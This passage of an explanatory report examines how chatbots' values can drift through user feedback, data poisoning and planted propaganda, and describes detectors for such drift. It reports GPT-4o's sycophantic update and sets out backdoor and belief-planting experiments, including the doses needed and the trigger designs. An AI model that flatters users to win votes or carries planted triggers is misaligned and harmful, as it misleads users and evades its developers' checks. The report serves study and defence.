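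This comparison used conversations that were safe up to that point. In the most hostile conversations, the smaller bot gave safe answers 64.2% of the time before it learned from the labels and 59.8% afterwards. The figure rose above 99% only when Xu and colleagues added examples of declining a sensitive subject. Learning what makes a good answer in general evidently did not teach the bot how to handle people who were goading it.

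BlenderBot 3 was meant to improve by learning from users, and its filters held back some of the worst data. Without them, the result could have been much worse. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Meta researchers found that a safety classifier's error rate rose from 4% to 31% when trolls made up half of the people labelling its data. But the bot's filters replaced users' judgement with that of paid annotators, who may not represent the public either.

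None of the tests measured the bot's political positions, although many conversations after the launch concerned divisive politics, Meta and its chief executive. Users recruited through a small advertising campaign before the launch had been much less hostile and less interested in those subjects. Xu and colleagues attribute some of this change in users to press coverage and social media posts. The mix of people giving feedback can therefore change within days because of news about a chatbot, even if the chatbot stays the same.

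### GPT-4o and flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI made users' ratings a more direct part of the training of ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The company released an update to GPT-4o, its main model, over 24 and 25 April. Contrary to OpenAI's intentions, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several reward signals score the model's responses during reinforcement learning, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal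 scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while users' votes score the flattering answer 0.3 higher. If the votes carry weight w and the primary signal carries 1 − w, flattery wins when

0.3w > 0.2(1 − w),

which means when w is above 0.4. Raising the votes' share of the reward from 35% to 45% would reverse which answer the training favours, even if the users' taste for flattery had not changed.

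OpenAI was more cautious about the cause than this example suggests. The update also changed how the model used memory and included fresher data. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually but that they "may have played a part" in combination. It said that the votes had probably amplified the shift and that memory made flattery worse in some cases. It did not publish a version of the model trained without the votes, which would have let outsiders isolate their effect. Its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, which was that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

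Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests of behaviour and a trial with a small share of users. The test results were generally good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The trial also went well. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of evidence that had helped to produce the problem, so a model that has learned to win votes should do well in them.

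Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because the numbers were good and the objections were subjective. It later said this was "the wrong call", added sycophancy tests to its release process, and committed to blocking releases over such problems.

The company noticed the problem by Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring. It changed the system prompt that night, which quickly reduced the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. xAI promised weekly updates to Grok 4.20 but has not disclosed whether they involved training on testers' votes. If they did, xAI would have had little time between versions to catch a similar fault.

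GPT-4o is the clearest case of value drift among these chatbots. The new version gave more priority to pleasing the user and less to candour. The change was unintended, it affected people throughout ChatGPT, and it would have continued until OpenAI replaced the weights or trained them again. But the model did not move toward a faction. Let u be a user's stated position on some question, from −1 to +1, and suppose that the average position of the model's answers to that user is

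x + k × u.

Drift toward a loud faction changes the model's default position, which is the one it takes when it has no information about the user. Flattery makes the model shift its answers further toward the views of whoever is asking. A left-wing and a right-wing user could both get more agreement from the April version even if its default position stayed neutral. A test with neutral questions would miss this, so testers also need to ask each question while posing as users with opposing views.

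The two effects could occur together. If most of the people who vote share one opinion and prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model without information about who is asking will learn to reward the opinion itself. Training would then move x toward the voters. OpenAI's accounts contain no evidence that this happened in April 2025.

### How far one user's votes can reach

The flattery came from the votes of many people. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single ordinary user could alter a model for everyone. The simulated attacker could only choose prompts and vote on the model's answers, and could not write those answers or access the training system.

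Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights. In the standard set-up, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker and the other 1,800 from a public collection of ratings that stood in for normal users. The researchers trained the model with KTO, a method that uses approvals and disapprovals without needing pairs of answers. They then asked it ordinary questions about the attacker's subject.

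The attacker had three kinds of goal: making the model treat an invented animal as real, planting false financial news, and making the model write code that skipped a basic security check. With the invented animal, the model chose the false statement in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in up to 65% afterwards. With the financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who checked only the model's abilities would have missed the attack.

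Adding ordinary votes did little to protect the model. In the financial news experiment, the attack still succeeded 73% of the time when 100 of the attacker's examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share. They suggest that the attacker's votes all move the weights in the same direction, while ordinary votes concern other subjects and don't counteract that movement.

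The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It went back to its earlier answers about the animal and the financial news with training sets of up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40% of them from the attacker. In a preliminary run with 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of free-form solutions with only the standard 200 examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to make it assert a new fact.

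Hillel and colleagues also tried DPO, which learns from pairs of answers. The false statement then appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice results and 5% of free answers. They call these effects comparable to those of KTO, but the multiple-choice effect is far smaller. The experiment shows that votes can change more than a model's tone, though the size of the effect depends heavily on the training method and on how the question is asked afterwards.

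The set-up favoured the attacker in ways that matter for a commercial chatbot. The votes trained the model directly, whereas OpenAI combines votes with other reward signals and Meta passed them through a reward model and filters. One person supplied a tenth of the data in the standard runs. If 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 had each voted once in a week, 100 malicious votes would have been one in 50,000, a share 500 times smaller than the one in 100 that Hillel and colleagues tested. The smaller share makes no difference if only the absolute number of malicious votes matters, but a result at 10,000 examples can't establish that this is still true at 5 million. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not examine.

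The choice of subject matters even more for values. No ordinary user in the experiment had an opinion about an animal that doesn't exist, so nobody voted against the attacker. On abortion or immigration, many users would vote against the attacker, and their votes would push the weights back. A single persistent person probably has the best chance of changing a model's output about an obscure local politician or a little-known company, because few other people ask or vote on those subjects. Changing its output on a major political question would take a large imbalance among the users who vote, or many accounts acting together.

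## Coordinated attempts to plant content

Most loud users post to persuade other people, but some organisations plant text for language models to ingest, in order to change the models' answers. Unlike ordinary loud users, these organisations control many accounts or websites and make them look independent.

Some real cases lack some of these features. Fans who publicly agree to flood a hashtag are coordinating openly, and the Russian state broadcaster RT spreads its government's views under its own name. Intent is the hardest feature to prove, because a post written to influence a model can be identical to a sincere one.

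Data poisoning is planting text for a model to train on, which can change its weights, while text planted where a chatbot will find it through search affects only the context. People often use the term "LLM grooming" for both, which has confused the debate over how well planting text works.

How much text attackers need to plant depends on their aim. A backdoor is a hidden trigger phrase that makes a model misbehave only when the phrase appears in the context. A planted false fact changes the model's answer to one narrow question for everyone who asks it. Only a general shift of opinion, which changes the model's positions on many questions, would be value drift in the full sense.

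### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of triggers. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published it in October 2025. They trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the normal training text. Each poisoned document paired a trigger phrase with gibberish.

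They then compared what each model wrote with and without the trigger, using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably broken down. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight model. The larger model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered far more than their share of the data.

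Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for other behaviours when they resumed training an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, and when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

In this experiment, Souly and colleagues did not test whether a trigger planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training, and they state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a study of whether planted text can make an AI agent take harmful actions, credits them with showing that such triggers survive, but they list this as an open question. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German trigger, so a developer may be able to counter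 a trigger without retraining the model from scratch.

### Planted text that survives post-training

In an earlier experiment that did include post-training, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*) trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO. In the main runs, they poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, or about 100 million.

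A gibberish trigger survived post-training and worked on up to 100% of prompts. So did a trigger that made the model repeat the text in its context, which could expose private instructions. A trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive, as the poisoned models were about as safe as clean ones.

The remaining attack used no trigger, which makes it the closest to a change in values. The researchers planted a preference in 50 product comparisons, such as between two brands of printer, and a wrong answer in 50 factual comparisons. After post-training, the models favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, even on wordings not in the training data. One 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

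Zhang and colleagues tried smaller doses only with the gibberish trigger. It clearly persisted at 0.001% of the data, or one million tokens, but not at a tenth of that. This agrees well with the later result, in which 420,000 tokens were enough but 100 documents, containing roughly 168,000 tokens, were not.

Nobody has established the smallest amount of text needed to plant a belief. A single narrow belief may need about as much as a trigger, and possibly less. The 0.1% figure makes the amount look a hundred times larger than for a trigger, but the researchers spread that text over many comparisons. If they divided it evenly, each comparison received only a million or two tokens.

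Filters would probably miss such text, because it is ordinary English without the usual signs of low quality. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless triggers in their own large training runs, in known amounts, and check which ones survive. Developers would then learn how exposed a commercial model is without having to wait for an attack.

### Dose and effect in preference data

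Attackers can also poison the preference comparisons used in post-training, which may include users' ratings. Fu, Sharma and colleagues tested 22 open models with up to 32 billion weights in *PoisonBench* (2024). In one test, they altered 3% of the preference pairs so that the preferred answer after a trigger phrase mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration.

The rise in mentions, averaged over the four subjects, ranged from 0.7 to 82 percentage points across models. Larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones in the Qwen2.5 family but less vulnerable in the Yi-1.5 family.

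The researchers also varied the poisoned share r between 0.01% and 5% and fitted a curve to the frequency f of the planted subject. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, the fit was

ln f = 143.37r − 7.41,

with r written as a fraction. The model would mention Tesla in 0.06% of its answers with no poisoned data, 0.07% at a dose of 0.1%, 0.25% at 1% and 4.5% at 3%. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can have a substantial effect. Their own curve suggests otherwise, at least for this model, since nearly all of the effect comes from the last percentage points. The preference data stayed the same size throughout, so the test can't show whether the share or the number of poisoned pairs mattered.

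Another test changed 5% of the pairs to favour answers that were worse in one respect. With the trigger present, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points on an automated scale, truthfulness by 2 to 20 and honesty by less than 12. Honesty may be harder to damage this way, or the answers in the original pairs may have differed less in honesty, so that reversing the pairs had less effect on the models.

Most models' scores changed by less than 2% when the trigger was absent, so a test that never includes it would find almost nothing. Models can also respond to triggers that weren't in the training data. When Fu and colleagues used the years 2024 and 2025 as triggers, Llama 3 8B's helpfulness score fell from about 63 to 27. The score was also low for 2026 and 2027 (28 and 32), although neither year appeared in the data.

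### Why an opinion takes more than a trigger

Next-token training moves a model's probabilities toward how often each token follows a given context in its data. If the trigger appears only in planted documents, gibberish follows it every time in the data, however much other text there is. The model only needs enough examples to learn the link. Clean text weakens the link indirectly, by changing the same weights, which is presumably why training on clean text weakened the German trigger only slowly.

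*PoisonBench* provides some support for this explanation. When the trigger was a phrase that was out of place in the conversation, it raised Llama 3 8B's mentions of Tesla by 94 points, while the word "please" raised them by only 7. People also write "please" in many clean examples, which teach the model to answer normally.

Planted text about a contested subject faces competition, just as an attacker's votes do. Suppose a training set already has N documents on the subject, a share h of them take the planter's side, and the planter adds M more. The planter's side then has the share

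s = (M + hN) / (M + N).

No existing documents contain the trigger, so the planted documents make up all of the training data on it, however few there are. To move a subject from an even split to 60% in favor of the planter's view, the planter must add a quarter as many documents as the training set already has on that subject. That means 250 documents if there are already 1,000, or 2.5 million if there are 10 million.

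So the 250-document result does not show that changing a model's values takes as few documents as planting a trigger. The survey experiments by Liu and colleagues are better evidence about opinions. Their models' answers changed less on questions outside the training data, so someone who wanted a general shift would have to plant content on many subjects separately.

Planting content takes the least effort on subjects that few people write about, such as a little-known village, because a modest campaign could supply most of the text.

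| Aim | Planted data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger, before post-training | 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens | Worked at every model size; 100 documents failed |
| Gibberish after a trigger, after post-training | 0.001% of pretraining data, about 1 million tokens | Survived |
| False facts and product preferences, after post-training | 0.1% of pretraining data, about 100 million tokens for many comparisons | Survived; smaller doses untested |
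| More mentions of a subject after a trigger | 3% of preference pairs | Rise of 0.7 to 82 points, depending on the model |
| General shift of opinion | Depends on how much opposing text exists | No planting experiment |

### The Pravda network

The most discussed real campaign is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) recounts that VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed it in February 2024 as a system of more than 190 sites. The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

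NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Pulse Z reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, put that year's rate at about 6,000 articles a day, or about 2.2 million a year. ISD found that the rate had risen to as many as 23,000 a day by May 2025.

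The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, warned in February 2025 that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. A month earlier, John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, had told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark is good evidence that someone hoped to influence AI this way, but not that the effort worked.

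NewsGuard published its audit in March 2025 (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). It tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the Moscow-based network, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%.

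Press reports then changed the meaning of the result. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) referred to training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard text it quoted referred to "retrieved data". The published results can't show whether the chatbots' answers came from training data or retrieved data, because they include no comparison with search turned off.

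### Why a second audit found 5%

On 22 April 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran a similar test for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a paper in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They put each of 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

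Much of the gap between 33.5% and 5% probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard's included "Why did Zelenskyy ban Truth Social?", according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025). This presupposes that Ukraine's president banned Donald Trump's social network, which had never been available in the country. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, lists no Pravda citations for that version.

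How often chatbots cited Pravda also varied with the subject of the prompt. Five of the 13 prompts came from NewsGuard's report, five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, and three concerned widely debunked claims. According to the published counts, chatbots cited Pravda in about 9% of answers to the NewsGuard prompts, 12.5% of answers to the prompts matching obscure stories, and none of the 96 answers about debunked claims.

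The choice of chatbots can also greatly change an average. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, and roughly three in ten of its answers contained one. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots and the second audit tested four, so their totals could have differed even with identical questions and scoring.

Neither sample supports a precise estimate of what ordinary users see. NewsGuard had identified 207 false claims on the network and tested 15. The 416 answers in the second audit came from 52 combinations of chatbot and prompt, and repeated answers from most of the chatbots rarely differed. Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary and criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its scoring rules. Without these, it is impossible to say how much each difference between the audits affected their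 results.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable coverage is scarce. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of prompts. But planted articles would have the most effect where they have the least competition, so a concentration of citations in data voids can't rule out grooming. Their better argument is that the network republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not other media cover the subject, which doesn't look like a plan to target gaps. The two explanations can both be true, as Lawfare has argued, since a gap in coverage makes planted text more likely to be cited.

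Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim cited a Pravda link as support. The others may have been based on other websites, training data or no source.

### Audits of other Russian sources

Later audits suggest that the Pravda network is a small part of the problem. In *Talking points*, a study for ISD, Maristany de las Casas (2025) put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited Russian state-attributed sources, but only two links led to the Pravda network. The chatbots cited state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian claim.

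Unlike the other chatbots, Grok cited individual X posts, including some by RT journalists and by influencers who often amplify RT. Maristany de las Casas did not count the influencers as state-attributed, so the published rate may understate how much pro-Kremlin material Grok cited.

In July 2026 the British think tank Demos reported on 3,000 answers that five models gave about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda outlet under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Reporters Without Borders then found that most chatbots gave users access to sanctioned Russian state media, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

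The highest rate comes from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which tested models on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media don't cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Of the answers that repeated the claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true, which comes to about 20% and 34% of all their answers.

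GDI also tested whether an exclusion list of 191 websites would protect Claude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. Blocking known sites may therefore do little if the same claims are available elsewhere, though 34 answers are too few to be sure.

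*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), by far the largest audit, covered Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election and analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, compared with 9.8% of English answers and 4.0% of Latvian answers. The Pravda network accounted for 1% of these citations, and overt Russian state media and institutions accounted for most of the rest.

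Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that the citations did not increase before the vote and that the answers were generally factual. Both findings count against a coordinated campaign as the main cause. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. The citations were also most common on well-documented subjects, which doesn't fit the data-void explanation unless the gap was in independent coverage in Russian.

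| Audit | Questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025 | 15 false stories from Pravda | Total not in the published summary | 33.5% repeated the story |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | Debunked and obscure claims | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Maristany de las Casas, 2025 | The war in Ukraine, from neutral to loaded | 300 | 18% cited Russian state-attributed sources |
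| Demos, via InternetUA, 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned outlet | 3,000 | About 17% supported the claim |
| GDI, 2026 | Claims without mainstream coverage | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, 2026 | The Latvian election | 18,263 | 4.0% to 34.6% cited hostile-state sources, depending on language |

These rates measure different things, so they do not form a trend. None of the audits shows that planted text changed a model's weights. The ISD, Demos, GDI and Latvian audits concern sources that chatbots found through search, as do the Pravda citations in the Harvard study. The access that Reporters Without Borders found is not evidence about training either. When a chatbot repeated a claim without a link, the audits can't show whether the claim came from search or from training.

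### What has reached training data

The most direct evidence on training comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for pretraining, held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

Those pages were available for training, but developers filter the archive first and may not have used them. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a training set that excludes the network's domains. Even if all 40,000 pages had been in a single monthly crawl of 2 billion, they would have been 0.002% of it. DFRLab predicts that the pages will almost certainly skew future models on issues that matter to Russian foreign policy. This is plausible for obscure claims but much less so for subjects with millions of competing pages.

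To test what Llama 3.1 405B had been trained on, the researchers gave it the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it completed the rest. It reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 RT article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model also completed a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Both texts, or copies of them, were therefore almost certainly in its training data.

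The model could not reproduce articles from a website run by Doppelgänger, a covert Russian campaign, even though nearly 10,000 of the site's pages had been archived. Meta may have filtered the articles out, or the model may not have memorised them. The method couldn't properly test for content from the Pravda network, because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles were published.

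A model can memorise a propaganda article well enough to complete it from the first sentence and still contradict it when answering a user's question. The researchers tested a base model without post-training, so their results do not show how a chatbot would answer. At least one model has memorised propaganda, but no published test has shown that this changed the model's values.

### Why live feeds suit planters

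Web campaigns can fail for technical reasons. Glassbridge, a group of pro-Chinese PR firms, has sites that use code to load their articles. Common Crawl doesn't run that code, so it archived mostly empty pages. The Pravda network took a year to go from 37 archived pages to 40,000. On X, by contrast, anyone can open an account, and each post is in a standard format that the platform's search system can read.

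Storm-1516, a Russian operation, already uses fake X accounts alongside websites and deepfake videos, and its false claims often get millions of views, according to NewsGuard (2025). DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) also reports links to the Pravda network in X's Community Notes. Neither finding shows that such material changed Grok's answers, but it could reach them fairly directly because Grok tends to cite individual posts.

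Someone planting content can also buy likes, reposts and followers, which would help most when a search ranks posts by popularity or a training set is selected by engagement. Blocking individual accounts is a weak defense because a campaign can open more accounts than X's search tool can exclude.

Speed helps coordinated posters most when news breaks, because hardly any reliable coverage exists in the first hour after an explosion or a resignation. A few dozen posts could then make up most of what a search returns. Reporters may correct the story by evening, but that would be too late for people who asked a model about it in the afternoon.

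Fast updates to the weights would also leave little time for review. VIGINUM exposed the Pravda network in February 2024, but the network's English-language site had been growing since 2023. A developer that trained on new material every month could have released several versions of its model before the exposure. Holding posts back for longer would have given it a chance to remove them.

A company that owns its platform has an advantage over a developer that crawls the web in detecting coordination. X can see when an account opened, how it logs in and which other accounts act together with it. This information can reveal coordination that isn't apparent from the posts. SpaceXAI has not disclosed whether it uses any of it to filter Grok's training data.

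## Detecting change in the incoming posts

A developer that trains a model on new posts every month can first check whether the new posts differ from older ones. Engineers have many statistical tools for this, and some companies already run them on the text their models receive. Because these tools measure change in the data rather than in the model, a change they detect is at best indirect evidence that the model's values have drifted.

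### Kinds of concept drift

Write X for a post and y for the correct output, such as "spam" or "not spam". Concept drift is a change over time in the joint probability

P(X, y) = P(X) × P(y | X).

The first factor describes which posts arrive, and the second describes which output is correct for a given post. Either can change without the other.

During a World Cup, posts about football multiply, so P(X) changes, but the correct label for each post stays the same. Researchers often call this virtual drift. In real drift, P(y | X) changes, so the same post can need a different label. Garcia, Abilio and colleagues, in *Concept Drift Adaptation in Text Stream Mining Settings*, describe a system that searched social media for reports of landslides, a word people also use for large election victories. A post saying only "What a landslide!" probably refers to a vote if it appears in an election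 week, but to a physical landslide if it appears during a week of storms. Some papers, including *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), use the term "concept drift" only for real drift.

Drift also differs in its timing. It can be sudden, as when a minister resigns and the conversation changes within the hour, or incremental, as when a neutral word slowly becomes an insult. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns alternate for a while before the new one wins, as when people switched back and forth between "Twitter" and "X". Recurring drift returns to an earlier pattern, as when posts about exam results reappear every summer. Törnberg estimated a reversal of X's partisan balance, which took up to four years and could have been incremental. A coordinated campaign can start overnight, so the drift it causes can be sudden.

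### The Drift Detection Method

The Drift Detection Method, which Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection*, tracks a classifier's error rate. The classifier labels posts one at a time, and someone then supplies the correct label. If pᵢ is the share of the first i posts that the classifier got wrong, the standard deviation of that share is

sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / i).

In a stable stream, the error rate should fall or level off as the classifier learns. The method stores the values of pᵢ and sᵢ from the point where their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 2s_min and an alarm when it reaches p_min + 3s_min.

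Suppose a filter for offensive posts has its best result, a 10% error rate, after 1,000 posts. Then s_min is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points, so the warning level is 11.9% and the alarm level is 12.85%. If the filter then starts misclassifying 20% of new posts, it will typically reach the warning level after about 106 more posts and the alarm level after about 240. The running error rate at the alarm is only 11.9%, because the method adds the current standard deviation to that rate before comparing it with the alarm level.

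After an alarm, the method trains a new classifier on the posts that arrived since the warning. In one of Gama and colleagues' artificial datasets with a sudden change, this cut a neural network's final error from 48.9% to 1.9%. With gradual change, the same network's error fell only from 23.3% to 22.5%, although a decision tree's error fell by almost half.

*Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) points out that the method becomes less sensitive after long periods without drift, because it averages errors over the whole time since the last drift. If the filter in the example had reached its best result after 10,000 posts, the same jump to 20% errors would cause an alarm after about 640 posts. According to *From XAI to MLOps* (2024), the method also can't detect a change in the inputs alone, because it uses only errors.

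Labels usually cost money, but next-token prediction doesn't need separate ones because the next word in the post is the right answer. Chen and colleagues used a similar idea in their design for a model that keeps up with Twitter. Their system tracks how well the model predicts words in live posts and starts a new round of training when the loss rises significantly. New slang and names also raise the loss, so a rise doesn't show that opinions have changed.

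### Adaptive windowing

A detector that compares this week with last week may miss a slow change, while one that compares this year with last year reacts late to a sudden one. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) presents ADWIN, an algorithm that doesn't require choosing the period in advance. It keeps a window of recent values from 0 to 1, such as 1 for each error and 0 for each correct label.

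ADWIN tries different ways of cutting the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. For each cut, it compares the difference between the two averages with the threshold

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and m = n₀n₁/n.

Here δ sets the tolerated risk of a false alarm. If the difference is larger than ε, ADWIN reports a change and drops the oldest values. The window therefore shrinks after a change and grows while the stream is stable, which makes smaller differences detectable.

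With δ at 5%, two parts of 1,000 posts each have to differ by 10.9 percentage points, and two parts of 10,000 posts each by 3.8 points. The formula is conservative because it assumes nothing about how the values vary. Practical versions usually use the values' variance to react sooner. Garcia and colleagues note that ADWIN takes more time and memory than some simpler detectors but dates changes more precisely.

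ADWIN can track values other than errors. A developer could record 1 for each post that supports rent caps and 0 for each that opposes them, and ADWIN would then track opinion in the stream without anyone deciding which side is right.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The third detector needs no labels of any kind. A language model first converts each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for posts with similar content. A formula called a kernel then scores the similarity of two embeddings a and b. A common choice is

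k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, compare two samples with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For older posts x and newer posts y, its square is

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

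The first two averages cover pairs of different posts within the same sample, and the third covers pairs with one post from each. If both samples come from the same distribution, old and new posts resemble each other as much as they resemble posts from their own period, and MMD² is close to 0. If average similarity is 0.60 among old posts, 0.62 among new posts and 0.55 between the two groups, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12.

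To judge whether 0.12 is large, the software can pool the posts, shuffle them into two random groups many times and recalculate the value each time. It raises an alarm if the real value exceeds, say, 95% of the shuffled ones. With this kernel, the MMD of two whole distributions is zero only if they are identical, so a large enough sample should reveal any difference in the embeddings. But the embeddings can lose information. If they place "rent caps work" very near "rent caps never work", a change from one to the other will hardly register.

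*Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* (Khaki, Aditya and colleagues, 2023) tested the method at Amazon on a classifier that recognised sentences about shopping. Over about three years of monthly data, the MMD between the training text and each month's text had a correlation of 0.77 with the classifier's loss. A second test started from a sample of Yelp reviews, half with one star and half with five. The MMD increased as the mix in new samples moved further from an even split. The method can therefore detect a change in the balance of opinion, at least when the two opinions are as far apart as one-star and five-star reviews.

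### How quickly posts change

Garcia and colleagues reviewed 48 papers on drift in text streams, selected from an initial 870 and published between 2018 and August 2024. They found only one dataset with labelled drifts. It contains tweets about the Brazilian football club Internacional, which had lost the first leg of a tie 2–0 and conceded again in the second before scoring three goals. Drift detectors picked up the change in supporters' mood during the second match. Without such labels, it is hard to count the real changes a detector misses. A football score is also a much clearer event than a change in political opinion.

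Chen and colleagues measured how fast the vocabulary of Twitter changes by listing the 40,000 most common hashtags for each year. Of the hashtags on the 2013 or the 2019 list, 78% were on only one of them, compared with 37% for ordinary words. The hashtag #usa often appeared in posts about the football World Cup in 2014 and in posts about American politics in 2017.

This turnover damaged some abilities much more than others. A model trained on 2016 tweets correctly predicted which country's hashtag belonged to a 2017 tweet 41% of the time, compared with 55% for a model trained on 2017 tweets. But models from 2018 and 2019 did about equally well at recognising offensive tweets from 2019.

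Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, compared five tasks on Twitter. They trained ten models on older tweets only, then on equally large sets that included tweets from the test period. Using only older tweets lowered average scores by

- 4.5 points for detecting hate speech,
- 2.4 points for finding names in a tweet,
- 1.7 points for working out what a name refers to,
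- 0.8 points for classifying topics, and
- nothing for judging whether a tweet was positive or negative, where scores rose by 0.1.

Ushio and Camacho-Collados attribute the losses mainly to names and events. That may also explain why hate speech topped their list, while Chen and colleagues found that offensive language hardly changed. The hate speech dataset was collected by searching for particular events, and its test tweets covered only 11 days in March 2015. The share of hateful tweets also differed between periods, and correcting for this reduced the average gap from 5.2% to 3.1%.

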